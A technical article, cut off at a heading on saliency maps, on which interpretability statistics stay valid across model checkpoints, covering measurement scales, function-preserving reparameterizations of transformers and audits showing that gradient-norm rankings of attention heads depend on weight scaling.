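# Which interpretability statistics can be compared across model checkpoints

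## What makes a measurement comparable between two checkpoints

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those parameters at one point in training or in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower data. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of these networks, and they use checkpoints to learn, for example, when a model acquired an ability or whether fine-tuning changed what it represents or only what it outputs. They usually compute the same statistic from the internals of two checkpoints and compare the results, but only some statistics can be compared this way.

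Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which moves information between positions. Feed-forward layers contain many units called neurons and process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position, often several thousand numbers long. A summary statistic is a single number, ranking or count computed from a model's parameters, activations or gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter. One summary statistic is probe accuracy, which is how often a small trained classifier, the probe, correctly predicts some property of the text from the activations.

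Pythia, a family of open language models, includes 154 public checkpoints of each model up to training step 143,000, most of them 1,000 steps apart (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026). *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) compares internal statistics across 11 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, an open model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for internal features that emerge, persist or disappear during pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends tracking how far the residual stream has moved from the starting model, because the training loss does not show where in the network the change is happening. It warns that a larger drift means only "more changed", and that the figure is informative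 only at matched training steps and alongside other evidence.

### Scales and meaningful statements

Psychologists have long asked which comparisons a set of numbers permits. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts measurements into four types of scale, which differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this scheme to AI systems, and it extends easily to measurements of their internals.

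| Scale | Permitted transformation | Perrier's example | Example inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabeling | type of architecture | index number of a neuron |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | position on a leaderboard | attention heads in order of importance |
| Interval | $ax+b$, with $a>0$ | capability score with an arbitrary zero | raw output of a linear probe |
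| Ratio | $ax$, with $a>0$ | training time, energy use | length of an activation vector |

A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth does not change under any permitted transformation. Temperature is the standard example. If yesterday was 10 °C and today is 20 °C, "today is twice as warm" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50 °F and 68 °F, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio depends on where the scale places its zero, so the statement is not meaningful. "The rise from 10 to 20 °C was twice the rise from 5 to 10 °C" remains true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, concludes more generally that observations are of little use to science if their truth depends on the choice of scale.

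A ratio of temperatures is meaningful only on a scale with a non-arbitrary zero. In kelvins, today is about 3.5 percent warmer than yesterday. Even an arbitrary zero takes some work to set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, choosing fixed points for thermometers involved complex empirical considerations.

The idea of meaningfulness holds up even though Stevens's theory has had critics and statisticians never generally accepted his rules about which averages suit which scale. It also applies to neural networks. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) identifies the most relevant counterpart here to an arbitrary unit, which is the coordinate system in which a model happens to hold its activations. Many parameter settings compute exactly the same function from inputs to outputs, so if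 a researcher interprets a statistic as a property of that function, the statistic must have the same value for all of them.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

A statistic can sit on a respectable scale within each checkpoint and still fail between them. Psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, has a name for the missing condition. A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both. The standard model is

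$$x_g = \tau_g + \Lambda_g\,\eta_g + \varepsilon_g ,$$

where $x_g$ is the observed score in group $g$, $\eta_g$ the trait that nobody observes directly, $\Lambda_g$ the loading (how much the score moves when the trait moves by one unit), $\tau_g$ the intercept (the score at zero trait) and $\varepsilon_g$ noise. Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of an online framework for testing interpretability methods, applies this model to scores for how faithfully a small part of a network accounts for a behavior, with tasks or model sizes as the groups. Checkpoints can take the same role.

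Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same trait in both groups. For checkpoints, the statistic must still measure the same property through the same mechanism. A probe for sentiment at layer 10 loses configural invariance if its output tracks review length later in training. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, $\Lambda_1=\Lambda_2$. A researcher can then compare gaps, and say, for example, that the difference between positive and negative reviews is wider at the later checkpoint. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal intercepts, $\tau_1=\tau_2$. Only then can the researcher compare levels and say that the property itself is stronger.

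For example, suppose the intercept is zero at both checkpoints, and the loading is 2 at the earlier one and 3 at the later one. If the property has strength 1 at both, the statistic rises 50 percent, from 2 to 3, which is a spurious change because the property stayed the same. If the property instead weakens from 1.5 to 1, the statistic is 3 at both checkpoints. This spurious stability is probably the more dangerous error, since a flat curve rarely prompts anyone to investigate.

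Invariance is harder to test than to define, because one score per checkpoint is not enough to estimate a loading, an intercept and a trait. Mechanistic Validity proposes scoring many circuits (subsets of a model's components) in each setting and correlating the two rankings. It treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance and one below 0.7 as a violation. The upper threshold seems too generous, because the rank correlation would still be 1 if every score were 0.2 higher at the later checkpoint, or if the scores were twice as spread out. A high rank correlation therefore supports ordinal comparisons, but comparisons of level need the framework's other check, which looks for individual test items that function differently between settings. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that stability of measurement is a relation between trained models, so inspecting a single model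 cannot establish it.

### Changes to a transformer that leave its function alone

The permitted transformations for a neural network have a precise definition. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write a network with parameters $\theta$ as $f(\theta,x)$ and call a transformation $g$ of the parameters a functional symmetry if

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,x)\quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and all inputs } x .$$

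A function-preserving reparameterization is a change of this kind. Transformers allow several families of them, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) catalogues these families in order to average the weights of separately trained models.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to renumber its neurons. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by $W_2$. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, replacing $W_1$ by $W_1P$ and $W_2$ by $P^\top W_2$ reorders the neurons, along with their bias terms. The layer's output stays the same because it is a sum over neurons, which can be added in any order. The heads of an attention layer can be reordered in the same way. The number in "neuron 412" is therefore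 nominal, meaning that it identifies the neuron but doesn't measure anything about it.

Paired matrices allow continuous changes. An attention head decides where to look by multiplying the input $X$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ and taking products of the results, so only the combination $W_QW_K^\top$ affects the output. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_Q\to W_QM,\qquad W_K\to W_KM^{-\top}$$

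leaves that combination as it was. The head's value and output matrices have the same freedom, with $W_V\to W_VM$ and $W_O\to M^{-1}W_O$. The special case that causes most trouble is reciprocal scaling: multiply one matrix of a pair by a positive number $c$ and the other by $1/c$.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows when reciprocal scaling is exact in current architectures. Many models encode word order with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys through position-dependent angles. This rules out most choices of $M$, but multiplication by a single number $c$ is still allowed because it commutes with every rotation. In grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head to save memory, all the query heads in a group must use the same $c$. Gated SwiGLU feed-forward layers permit a separate $c$ for each channel, applied to the "up" matrix and undone in the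 "down" matrix, with the gate unchanged. The gradients of the two paired matrices scale in opposite directions, which makes rankings of heads by gradient size unreliable.

The last family acts on the residual stream as a whole. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors and so preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose one multiplies every activation in the stream by $Q$, and adjusts every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it. Whether the model's function survives depends on the normalization step in front of each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. That quantity depends only on the vector's length, so

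$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^\top=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X),$$

and any rotation is admissible. *SliceGPT* (2024) builds a method for shrinking language models on this identity. LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction, the vector $\mathbf 1$ whose entries all equal one. Karasan accordingly admits for LayerNorm only the orthogonal matrices that leave the mean direction in place, $R\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$.

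RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate, and these gains must be folded into the next matrix before the stream can be rotated freely. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only orthogonal changes left are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Li and Shen show how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model by building the mean subtraction into the weights, after which the centered stream can again be rotated freely. For a claim about the model's function, the widest class of changes seems to be the right one, since the rewritten model gives the same outputs.

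Numerical tests support the algebra. Sweeney applied random admissible relabelings to seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, and no logit (the raw score a model assigns to a possible output) changed by more than about 0.00013. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which is inadmissible because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, the outputs changed by 105.8.

RMSNorm also cancels uniform rescaling, so multiplying the entire residual stream by any positive number leaves the outputs unchanged, as Li and Shen note. In practice this is slightly inexact because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and Kim therefore excludes such near-symmetries. The length of an activation is thus a ratio-scale quantity with an arbitrary unit.

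These transformations also occur in practice. Kim points to standard compression tools that balance weight ranges between adjacent layers, or rotate the internal representation before deleting parts of it, so a published checkpoint may have undergone one. The list of known symmetries may also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report that the known symmetries provably account for every way of writing the same function in some simple networks, but that networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity can have hidden ones. A statistic that changes under any listed symmetry depends on the choice of coordinates, but one that stays the same under all of them has met only a minimum requirement for comparison.

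### A rotation worked through

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and two inputs have activations $h=(3,1)$ and $k=(1,2)$. Rotating the stream by 90 degrees sends $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$, so the activations become $(-1,3)$ and $(-2,1)$. If the model uses RMSNorm and we adjust the weights to match the rotation, every output stays the same. The table also includes a 45-degree rotation for comparison.

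| Statistic | Original | After 90° | After 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate of $h$ | 3 | −1 | 1.41 |
| Which coordinate of $h$ is largest | first | second | second |
| Sum of absolute values of $h$ | 4 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Cosine between $h$ and its original version | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Distance of $h$ from its original version | 0 | 4.47 | 2.42 |
| Length of $h$ | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Cosine between $h$ and $k$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
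| Score of a probe that rotates with the stream | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first coordinate is also the score of a probe with direction $(1,0)$ that was fitted before the rotation and reused after it. The score changes sign, so a classifier with a threshold at zero would now classify $h$ the opposite way. The cosine of 0 between the old and new versions of the same activation would be described in most write-ups as a complete reorganization of the representation, and the distance of 4.47 as a large drift, even though the model is the same. The rotation preserves lengths and the angles between activations from the same checkpoint.

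The third row shows why one convenient rotation is a poor test. A quarter turn is a signed permutation that swaps the two axes and flips a sign. Statistics that measure how unevenly an activation spreads over its coordinates, such as the sum of absolute values, stay the same under a quarter turn but change under a 45-degree rotation. Neither rotation is admissible under LayerNorm, because the only orthogonal matrices in two dimensions that preserve $(1,1)$ are the identity and the swap of the two coordinates.

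### Four requirements

To be comparable between two checkpoints, a statistic must be invariant to irrelevant changes, sensitive to the changes that matter, and have a known zero and a common unit.

A statistic with too little invariance shows spurious changes between checkpoints, as the statistics in the upper rows of the table do. The amount of invariance needed depends on the claim the statistic is meant to support.

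The known zero is the null baseline, the value that a statistic takes when the relation it should detect is absent. This value is often not the number zero. In Sweeney's work, matching the coordinates of two separately pretrained models by the correlation of their activations gave a negative sign for about half of the matched pairs. This isn't evidence that training flipped half of the axes, because noise alone produces about the same fraction. When Sweeney shuffled the rows of data so that no true correspondence remained, the fraction of negative signs was 0.497 ± 0.008. The baseline can also differ between checkpoints, in which case two raw values are hard to compare without the baseline for each.

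The common unit corresponds to equal loadings. Suppose the activations for a concept shift by 3 units at one checkpoint and by 6 at a later one, while the typical length of an activation has also doubled. RMSNorm would cancel a uniform doubling, so the larger shift may have no larger effect on the output. Dividing each shift by the typical length solves the problem here, but how we define "typical" can also create differences between checkpoints.

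The more kinds of change a statistic is invariant to, the fewer it can detect, and at the extreme it detects nothing. Suppose a statistic is invariant to all invertible linear maps of the activations, and a researcher computes it on $n$ inputs in a stream of width $d$, with $n\le d$. If the $n$ activation vectors are linearly independent at both checkpoints, some invertible matrix maps the earlier set exactly onto the later one, so the statistic has the same value at both, whatever the model learned in between. In a stream of width 4,096, the researcher therefore needs more than 4,096 inputs before the statistic can vary at all.

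Statistics with weaker invariances can also show spurious stability. Let $h=(3,1)$ be the activation for a true sentence and $k=(1,2)$ the activation for a false one, and suppose further training swaps the two but leaves the later layers unchanged. The model now answers "false" to the true sentence. The average length of the activations and the angle between them stay the same, and a new probe trained on the later checkpoint separates true from false as well as before. The probe from the earlier checkpoint would get both wrong. Researchers have built tests that rate similarity measures on how well they detect changes in function and how well they ignore other changes.

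### Do checkpoints of one run share a coordinate system?

A practitioner may object that comparing two checkpoints of the same run doesn't require invariant statistics. Training produces the later checkpoint from the earlier one in small steps, none of which applies a random rotation, so neuron 412 at step 20,000 is the continuation of neuron 412 at step 10,000. On this view, comparing coordinates directly is legitimate, and a statistic that discards them loses information.

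The evidence for this is fairly good. Sweeney matched coordinates by their activations between several base models and models made from them by further training. Coordinates matched themselves, with the same sign, in 96.2 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical variant, and in 100 percent for several other pairs. This did not hold for models from separate pretraining runs. Carrying coordinates over unchanged from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an $R^2$ of −0.971 on held-out data, much worse than guessing the average. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that probes for text authorship transfer between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss. In 94 percent of model-and-layer combinations, the loss was at most 0.10 in $d'$, which measures the separation between two classes in standard deviations. But the probes transferred only partly at the position after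 the text.

Whether a measurement carries over to later checkpoints also depends on the tool used to make it. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict from the hidden states of early Apertus checkpoints whether the model would solve a task. These probes still scored between 0.716 and 0.768 on later checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance. An alternative that attaches small trainable adapters to the model's weights fell in one case from 0.67 to 0.56 when applied to later checkpoints.

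So the objection is partly right, but its best support comes from models that had largely finished pretraining. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) both report that the residual stream can rotate substantially within a single run over longer or more turbulent stretches of training. Even if two checkpoints share a coordinate system, so that coordinate 17 is the same coordinate in both, its unit or zero may have changed.

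The answer to this objection depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is about the model's function, for instance that the later checkpoint's answers depend more on the last sentence of the prompt, the statistic must be invariant to every function-preserving reparameterization, even if the checkpoints share an origin. If the statistic can differ between two parameter settings with identical outputs, then a difference between checkpoints may reflect a change in function, a move among equivalent settings, or both, and the statistic alone isn't enough to determine which. Routine training can cause such moves. For example, weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, can shorten activation vectors even where normalization cancels the effect on the output.

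Claims about the representation concern how activations at some layer arrange the inputs. Two models with the same outputs can build those outputs in different layers, so the function does not determine whether such a claim is true. Which changes to the activations are irrelevant depends on the wording of the claim. "French and English sentences lie closer together, relative to the overall spread, at the later checkpoint" must remain true under rotation and uniform rescaling. Karasan ascribes this invariance to centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used index of similarity between two sets of activations. An arbitrary invertible linear map can change the relative distances, so it is relevant to this claim. "A linear probe can tell French from English" should remain true under any invertible linear map, because a freshly trained linear probe can undo it.

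Some claims describe the parameters in their own coordinates, such as the claim that the weights into neuron 412 doubled between two steps. These claims are useful because the optimizer works in those coordinates. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, and Sweeney shows that a general rotation would turn those averages into quantities that AdamW does not store. Two checkpoints with identical outputs can therefore train differently from that point on. A safety team that uses a stored probe to monitor a model still in training depends on the same coordinates. The team needs to know whether the old direction still works on the new checkpoint, and a fully invariant statistic would hide the probe's failure. However, coordinate claims hold only within one line of descent, and only after somebody has checked, as Sweeney did, that the coordinates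 stayed in place.

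## Ranking attention heads by gradient size

Researchers often use the size of a gradient to measure importance. To prune attention heads, they score each head by the norm (length) of the gradient of the loss (the model's error on a set of examples) with respect to the head's matrices, then remove the heads with the lowest scores. They use similar scores to decide which examples to clip in privacy-preserving training and how much capacity to give each part of a fine-tuning adapter. Across a series of checkpoints, a rising score would suggest that a head is becoming more important. Kim shows that these scores depend on how a model stores its heads as well as on what the heads do.

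### The same head in different units

Reciprocal scaling multiplies a head's query matrix $W_Q$ by a positive number $c$ and divides its key matrix $W_K$ by $c$. This leaves the product $W_QW_K^\top$ unchanged, and so every output of the model, but it scales the query gradient by $1/c$ and the key gradient by $c$. If $c=10$, adding 0.01 to an entry of the enlarged query matrix has the same effect as adding 0.001 to the original entry, so the loss is one tenth as sensitive to changes in that matrix. It is ten times as sensitive to changes in the key matrix, which has shrunk.

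Suppose a head's query gradient has norm 3 and its key gradient has norm 4. The usual joint score is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the head ranks below another head that scores 10. Multiplying the first head's query weights by $c=10$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ doesn't change what the model computes, but it changes the gradient norms to 0.3 and 40. The joint score rises to just over 40, and the head now ranks above the other one. Any $c$ above about 2.5 is enough to reverse the ranking.

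### Any ranking is possible

Let $q$ and $k$ be the norms of a head's query and key gradients. After rescaling by $c$, the joint score $S$ satisfies

$$S(c)^2=\frac{q^2}{c^2}+k^2c^2 .$$

The score grows without limit as $c$ becomes very large or very small. Its minimum is $\sqrt{2qk}$, which occurs where the two terms are equal, at $c^2=q/k$. For the head in the example, the minimum is about 4.9. Because $S$ varies continuously with $c$, the head can have any score from its minimum upward.

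Kim's main theorem extends this to whole rankings. It assumes that the loss is differentiable, that there are at least two heads, that one can rescale each head independently without changing the function or the loss, and that no head has a query or key gradient of zero. Under these assumptions, for every ordering of the heads, some choice of scales $c_1,\dots,c_H$ puts the gradient scores in that order.

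To put the heads in any desired order, we can choose a number $T$ above the highest of their floors and assign them the target scores $T+1$, $T+2$ and so on, in that order. Each head can reach its target because the target is above its floor. The required scale for a head with target $t$ is $c=\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is a positive solution of $k^2x^2-t^2x+q^2=0$. A method that prunes the lowest-scoring heads can therefore return any set of heads of the size being pruned, depending on how the model stores its weights.

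The conditions hold for standard attention heads and for the channels of SwiGLU feed-forward layers. In grouped-query attention, the theorem applies to the order of the groups of heads that share a key matrix, not to the order of individual heads. A head whose two gradients are both exactly zero scores zero at every scale, so it is meaningful to say that a head has no gradient, even though it is not meaningful to say that one head has a larger gradient than another.

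Kim applied the construction to a layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 reversed the ranking of all 12 heads. No prediction changed, and every logit changed by less than 0.00001.

### The audit and its results

Kim proposes an audit to find out whether this matters for a particular score. The auditor chooses a transformation that preserves the model's function exactly, applies it to a copy of the model, and runs both versions on the same examples. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because a difference in scores could come from a difference in function. If the outputs match, the auditor computes the scores for both versions and compares the rankings, the average size of the scores, and the decisions based on them, such as which heads to prune. Finally, the auditor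 repeats the comparison with a score that the transformation should not change.

Kim ran 66 of these audits on single layers of four kinds of language model, all fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. Some audits rescaled the query and key matrices, and others rescaled the value and output matrices, which can be rescaled in the same way. Each layer had 12 heads, and Kim gave each head a different scale, from 0.125 to 10. These rescalings are large, since the highest scale is 80 times the lowest.

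Rescaling changed no predicted labels in any audit. In the median audit, however, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three, which is no better than the median overlap between two random selections of three heads from twelve. The average gradient score also changed by a median factor of 2.98, so a researcher plotting it over training would have seen it roughly triple between two copies of the same model.

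Smaller rescalings had less effect. In a separate series of 324 audits on DistilBERT, Kim varied the range of scales, the examples and the layer. The table gives the average overlap of the top three heads, which would be 0.25 under random selection. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between pruning by the original scores and pruning by the rescaled ones. It comes from a test that pruned 15 percent of all heads in RoBERTa, another language model, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases.

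| Range of scales | Largest scale divided by smallest | Mean top-3 overlap, DistilBERT | Accuracy gap after pruning, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 4 | 0.787 | 17.89 points |
| 0.25 to 4 | 16 | 0.605 | 18.38 points |
| 0.125 to 10 | 80 | 0.512 | 19.85 points |

Even at the widest range, the DistilBERT rankings kept some of their original information. The accuracy gap depends heavily on the task. When Kim repeated the mildest pruning test on a RoBERTa model for film reviews, the two versions again selected different heads, but their accuracy differed by less than one point.

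The largest gap came from ELECTRA, also fine-tuned on film reviews. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices in every layer, using the widest range, and then pruned the 22 lowest-scoring of the model's 144 heads. Of those 22 heads, 18 were the same before and after rescaling. Pruning by the original scores reduced accuracy from 95.18 percent to 50.92 percent, about the level of guessing, while pruning by the rescaled scores reduced it only to 94.84 percent. Pruning by the original scores removed every head in the final layer, but pruning by the rescaled scores left two of them.

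The disastrous selection came from the published checkpoint, not the artificially rescaled copy. So the ELECTRA case shows two separate weaknesses in the raw gradient score: it depends on the units, and even in the model's own units it poorly identified the heads the model needed.

### Scores that survive rescaling

One remedy is to measure importance at the output. Kim removes a head's contribution and records how far the logits move:

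$$I_h=\sqrt{\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert z(x)-z_{\setminus h}(x)\rVert^2\ },$$

where $z(x)$ is the vector of logits for input $x$ and $z_{\setminus h}(x)$ is the same vector without head $h$. This ablation score depends only on what the head contributes, so its units cannot matter. It is also the most expensive remedy, because it needs an extra run of the model for every head.

A remedy that needs less computation multiplies the norm of each gradient by the norm of its matrix, then combines the products for the head's matrices as before. Kim calls the result the path-normalized score. If both matrices in the earlier example have norm 2, the score is $\sqrt{(2\cdot3)^2+(2\cdot4)^2}=10$. After rescaling with $c=10$, the matrices have norms 20 and 0.2, and the score is still $\sqrt{(20\cdot0.3)^2+(0.2\cdot40)^2}=10$.

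Alternatively, one can standardize every head before measuring anything. Canonical balancing multiplies the query matrix by $\sqrt{\lVert W_K\rVert/\lVert W_Q\rVert}$ and divides the key matrix by the same number, which makes their norms equal. In the example, this changes the norms from 20 and 0.2 back to 2 and 2. Any existing gradient score then works without modification, but equal norms are a convention, and other conventions would give different rankings. In all 66 audits, ablation, path normalization and balancing each selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

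Path normalization and balancing deal only with multiplication by a single number. As the catalogue of symmetries in the previous section showed, standard attention allows any invertible matrix $M$ in place of $c$, and an $M$ that mixes directions can change both scores. Kim's fourth remedy covers this case. For a product $BA$, such as $B=W_Q$ and $A=W_K^\top$, let $D_B$ and $D_A$ be the gradients with respect to the two factors, and let $P=B^\top B$, $R=AA^\top$ and $\Psi=D_AA^\top$. The quotient score $I$ is given by

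$$I^2=\operatorname{tr}(P^{-1}D_AD_A^\top)+\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}D_B^\top D_B)-\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}\Psi^\top P^{-1}\Psi).$$

If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and the loss has gradient $z$ with respect to their product, each of the three terms equals $z^2$, so the score is $|z|$. For matrices, the score is the norm of the gradient with respect to the product, restricted to the directions in which the product can move without changing its rank. The first two terms count some of these directions twice, and the third corrects for this. Kim proves that the score stays the same for every invertible $M$, assuming that the factors have full rank and that the loss depends on them only through their product. Query and key matrices violate the second assumption in models with RoPE, because a position-dependent rotation sits between them.

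Rescaling does not affect some popular importance scores. One method attaches a multiplier to each head's output and takes the derivative with respect to that multiplier. Rescaling doesn't change the head's output, so it doesn't change this derivative either. Taylor scores, which multiply each weight by its own gradient, are also unchanged by reciprocal rescaling because the changes to the weight and its gradient cancel. Kim's results are therefore evidence against using raw gradient norms to rank heads, but not against every gradient-based ranking.

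Kim acknowledges that an invariant score isn't necessarily useful. Balancing led to the same heads being pruned from the original and rescaled versions of ELECTRA, but removing them could still harm the model.

Gradient scores can also shrink between checkpoints for a reason unrelated to rescaling. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every parameter gradient contains the factor $p-y$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.99, the error in that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.01, and all else equal, every head's gradient score falls by a factor of 40, including the path-normalized and quotient scores. A smaller score at the later checkpoint may therefore mean only that the model fits the examples better. Dividing each score by the total over all heads removes a decline that all heads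 share, and supports a claim about a head's share of the total. Ablation avoids the factor $p-y$, but logits often grow during training, so the unit used to measure ablation effects can change too.

### How far ordinary training moves the balance

The theorem permits any scale, but training might never produce extreme ones. Kim compared the norms of paired matrices in eight public checkpoints, seven language models and one image classifier. Balancing every pair would require scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. The norms of paired query and key matrices differed by a factor of at most 1.19, and those of paired value and output matrices by at most 1.43.

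Rescaling by $c$ changes a joint score by at most a factor of $c$ or $1/c$, whichever is larger. Given the numbers above, balancing any of the eight checkpoints would change no head's score by more than a factor of 1.2. Two heads could trade places only if their scores were within a factor of about 1.43, so a head with twice the gradient of another would stay ahead.

Kim is more pessimistic, advising that if a decision changes under scales of 0.5 to 2, variation of the size found in ordinary checkpoints is enough to change it. This seems too strong, because those scales differ by a factor of 4 from one head to another, while the balancing scales in the eight checkpoints differ by a factor of 1.3. Kim's own results also suggest a smaller effect. When Kim removed the highest-scoring heads of RoBERTa in four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time, accuracy ended at 68.63 percent for both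 the published checkpoint and the balanced version, against 82.11 percent for the heavily rescaled copy. When Kim removed the lowest-scoring heads instead, the published and balanced versions ended at 89.22 and 88.24 percent.

However, the eight checkpoints are a narrow sample. Four are versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on different tasks, none is a large text-generating model, and all are finished models. For comparisons over time, a change in the balance between a head's matrices matters more than the balance itself, because if their ratio is the same at both checkpoints, the head is still measured in the same units.

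There is a theoretical reason to expect little change. Since the loss stays the same when $c$ varies, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c=1$ this gives

$$\langle W_Q,\nabla_{W_Q}L\rangle=\langle W_K,\nabla_{W_K}L\rangle ,$$

where the brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, $\lVert W_Q\rVert^2$ changes at a rate of minus twice the left side and $\lVert W_K\rVert^2$ at minus twice the right side. The two rates are equal, so $\lVert W_Q\rVert^2-\lVert W_K\rVert^2$ never changes. Training of this kind could not turn norms of 2 and 2 into 20 and 0.2, because the difference of squares would have to rise from 0 to about 400.

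*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives every quantity that gradient flow conserves in a single attention layer. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives a provably complete list for layers with several heads, including grouped-query attention. When each head has its own key matrix, the whole matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K$ stays fixed, and so does its counterpart for values and outputs. A query-key pair for which this matrix starts at zero therefore stays balanced. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) also derives this result for a single-layer model.

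Pairs that start with unequal norms can still change their ratio, because gradient flow preserves only the difference between their squared norms. If the squared norms start at 1 and 4 and grow to 33 and 36, the difference remains 3, but the ratio of the norms falls from 2 to 1.04, and the scale needed to balance the pair falls from 1.41 to 1.02. Raw gradients from the start and end of such a run are therefore in different units, even under ideal conditions.

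Real training takes finite steps, which gradually break the conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 updates, using plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. They compared how far the difference matrices, which gradient flow conserves, drifted with how far the corresponding unconserved sums did. For queries and keys, the differences drifted much less than the sums. For values and outputs in two of the six layers, this was true only during the first 5,000 updates.

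Most large language models train with AdamW, to which the argument does not apply, because AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately. AdamW also includes weight decay, and this pushes paired matrices toward balance. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, analyze gradient flow with an added penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2+\lVert W_K\rVert^2)$. The penalty shrinks each squared norm at a rate proportional to its size, so the difference $D$ between them decays exponentially:

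$$D(t)=D(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

The result also extends to training with momentum and to the decoupled weight decay that AdamW uses. Weight decay should therefore reduce an initial imbalance over a long pretraining run, and the units of the gradients may shift as it does.

The most direct evidence about checkpoints of a single run comes from Kim, who fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews for three epochs with AdamW and measured all 72 heads after each epoch. Accuracy rose from 50.92 to 90.48 percent, while the median and maximum imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. Individual heads could have shifted without changing these two figures, but a large shift across the heads would have changed them. Weight decay was also far too weak in this run to change the balance noticeably, since at the learning rate and decay strength used, it shrank the weights by at most two parts in ten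 million per step.

Evidence from pretraining is more limited. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tracks the product $W_QW_K^\top$ through the training of OLMo-2-1B models and finds that stronger weight decay lowers its effective rank. This fits the theory of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which balance between the two matrices leads to low rank. But the rank of the product does not determine how its size is divided between the factors, and with the default weight decay the matrices kept nearly full rank.

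None of these studies tracked the balance through the pretraining of a large language model, though doing so would be easy because it requires only the stored weights. A researcher who wants to compare raw gradient scores at two checkpoints can compute every head's balancing scale at both, and use balanced or path-normalized scores if the scales have changed. This check matters most when a compression tool has rescaled one of the checkpoints. If someone then fine-tunes the rescaled model with enough weight decay, its paired matrices will drift back toward balance, and that drift alone will change its raw gradient scores.

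## Comparing saliency maps during training

A saliency map, or input attribution, scores how much each part of an input, usually a pixel or token, contributed to one of the model's outputs. Researchers compare these maps across checkpoints to find out whether a model has started to rely on different evidence. Many maps come from gradients with respect to the input, not the parameters, so the rescaling that scrambled Kim's rankings of attention heads does not affect them. But researchers still have to choose which output to explain, which reference input to use, whether to keep the scores' signs, and how to rescale each map.

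### Three kinds of attribution

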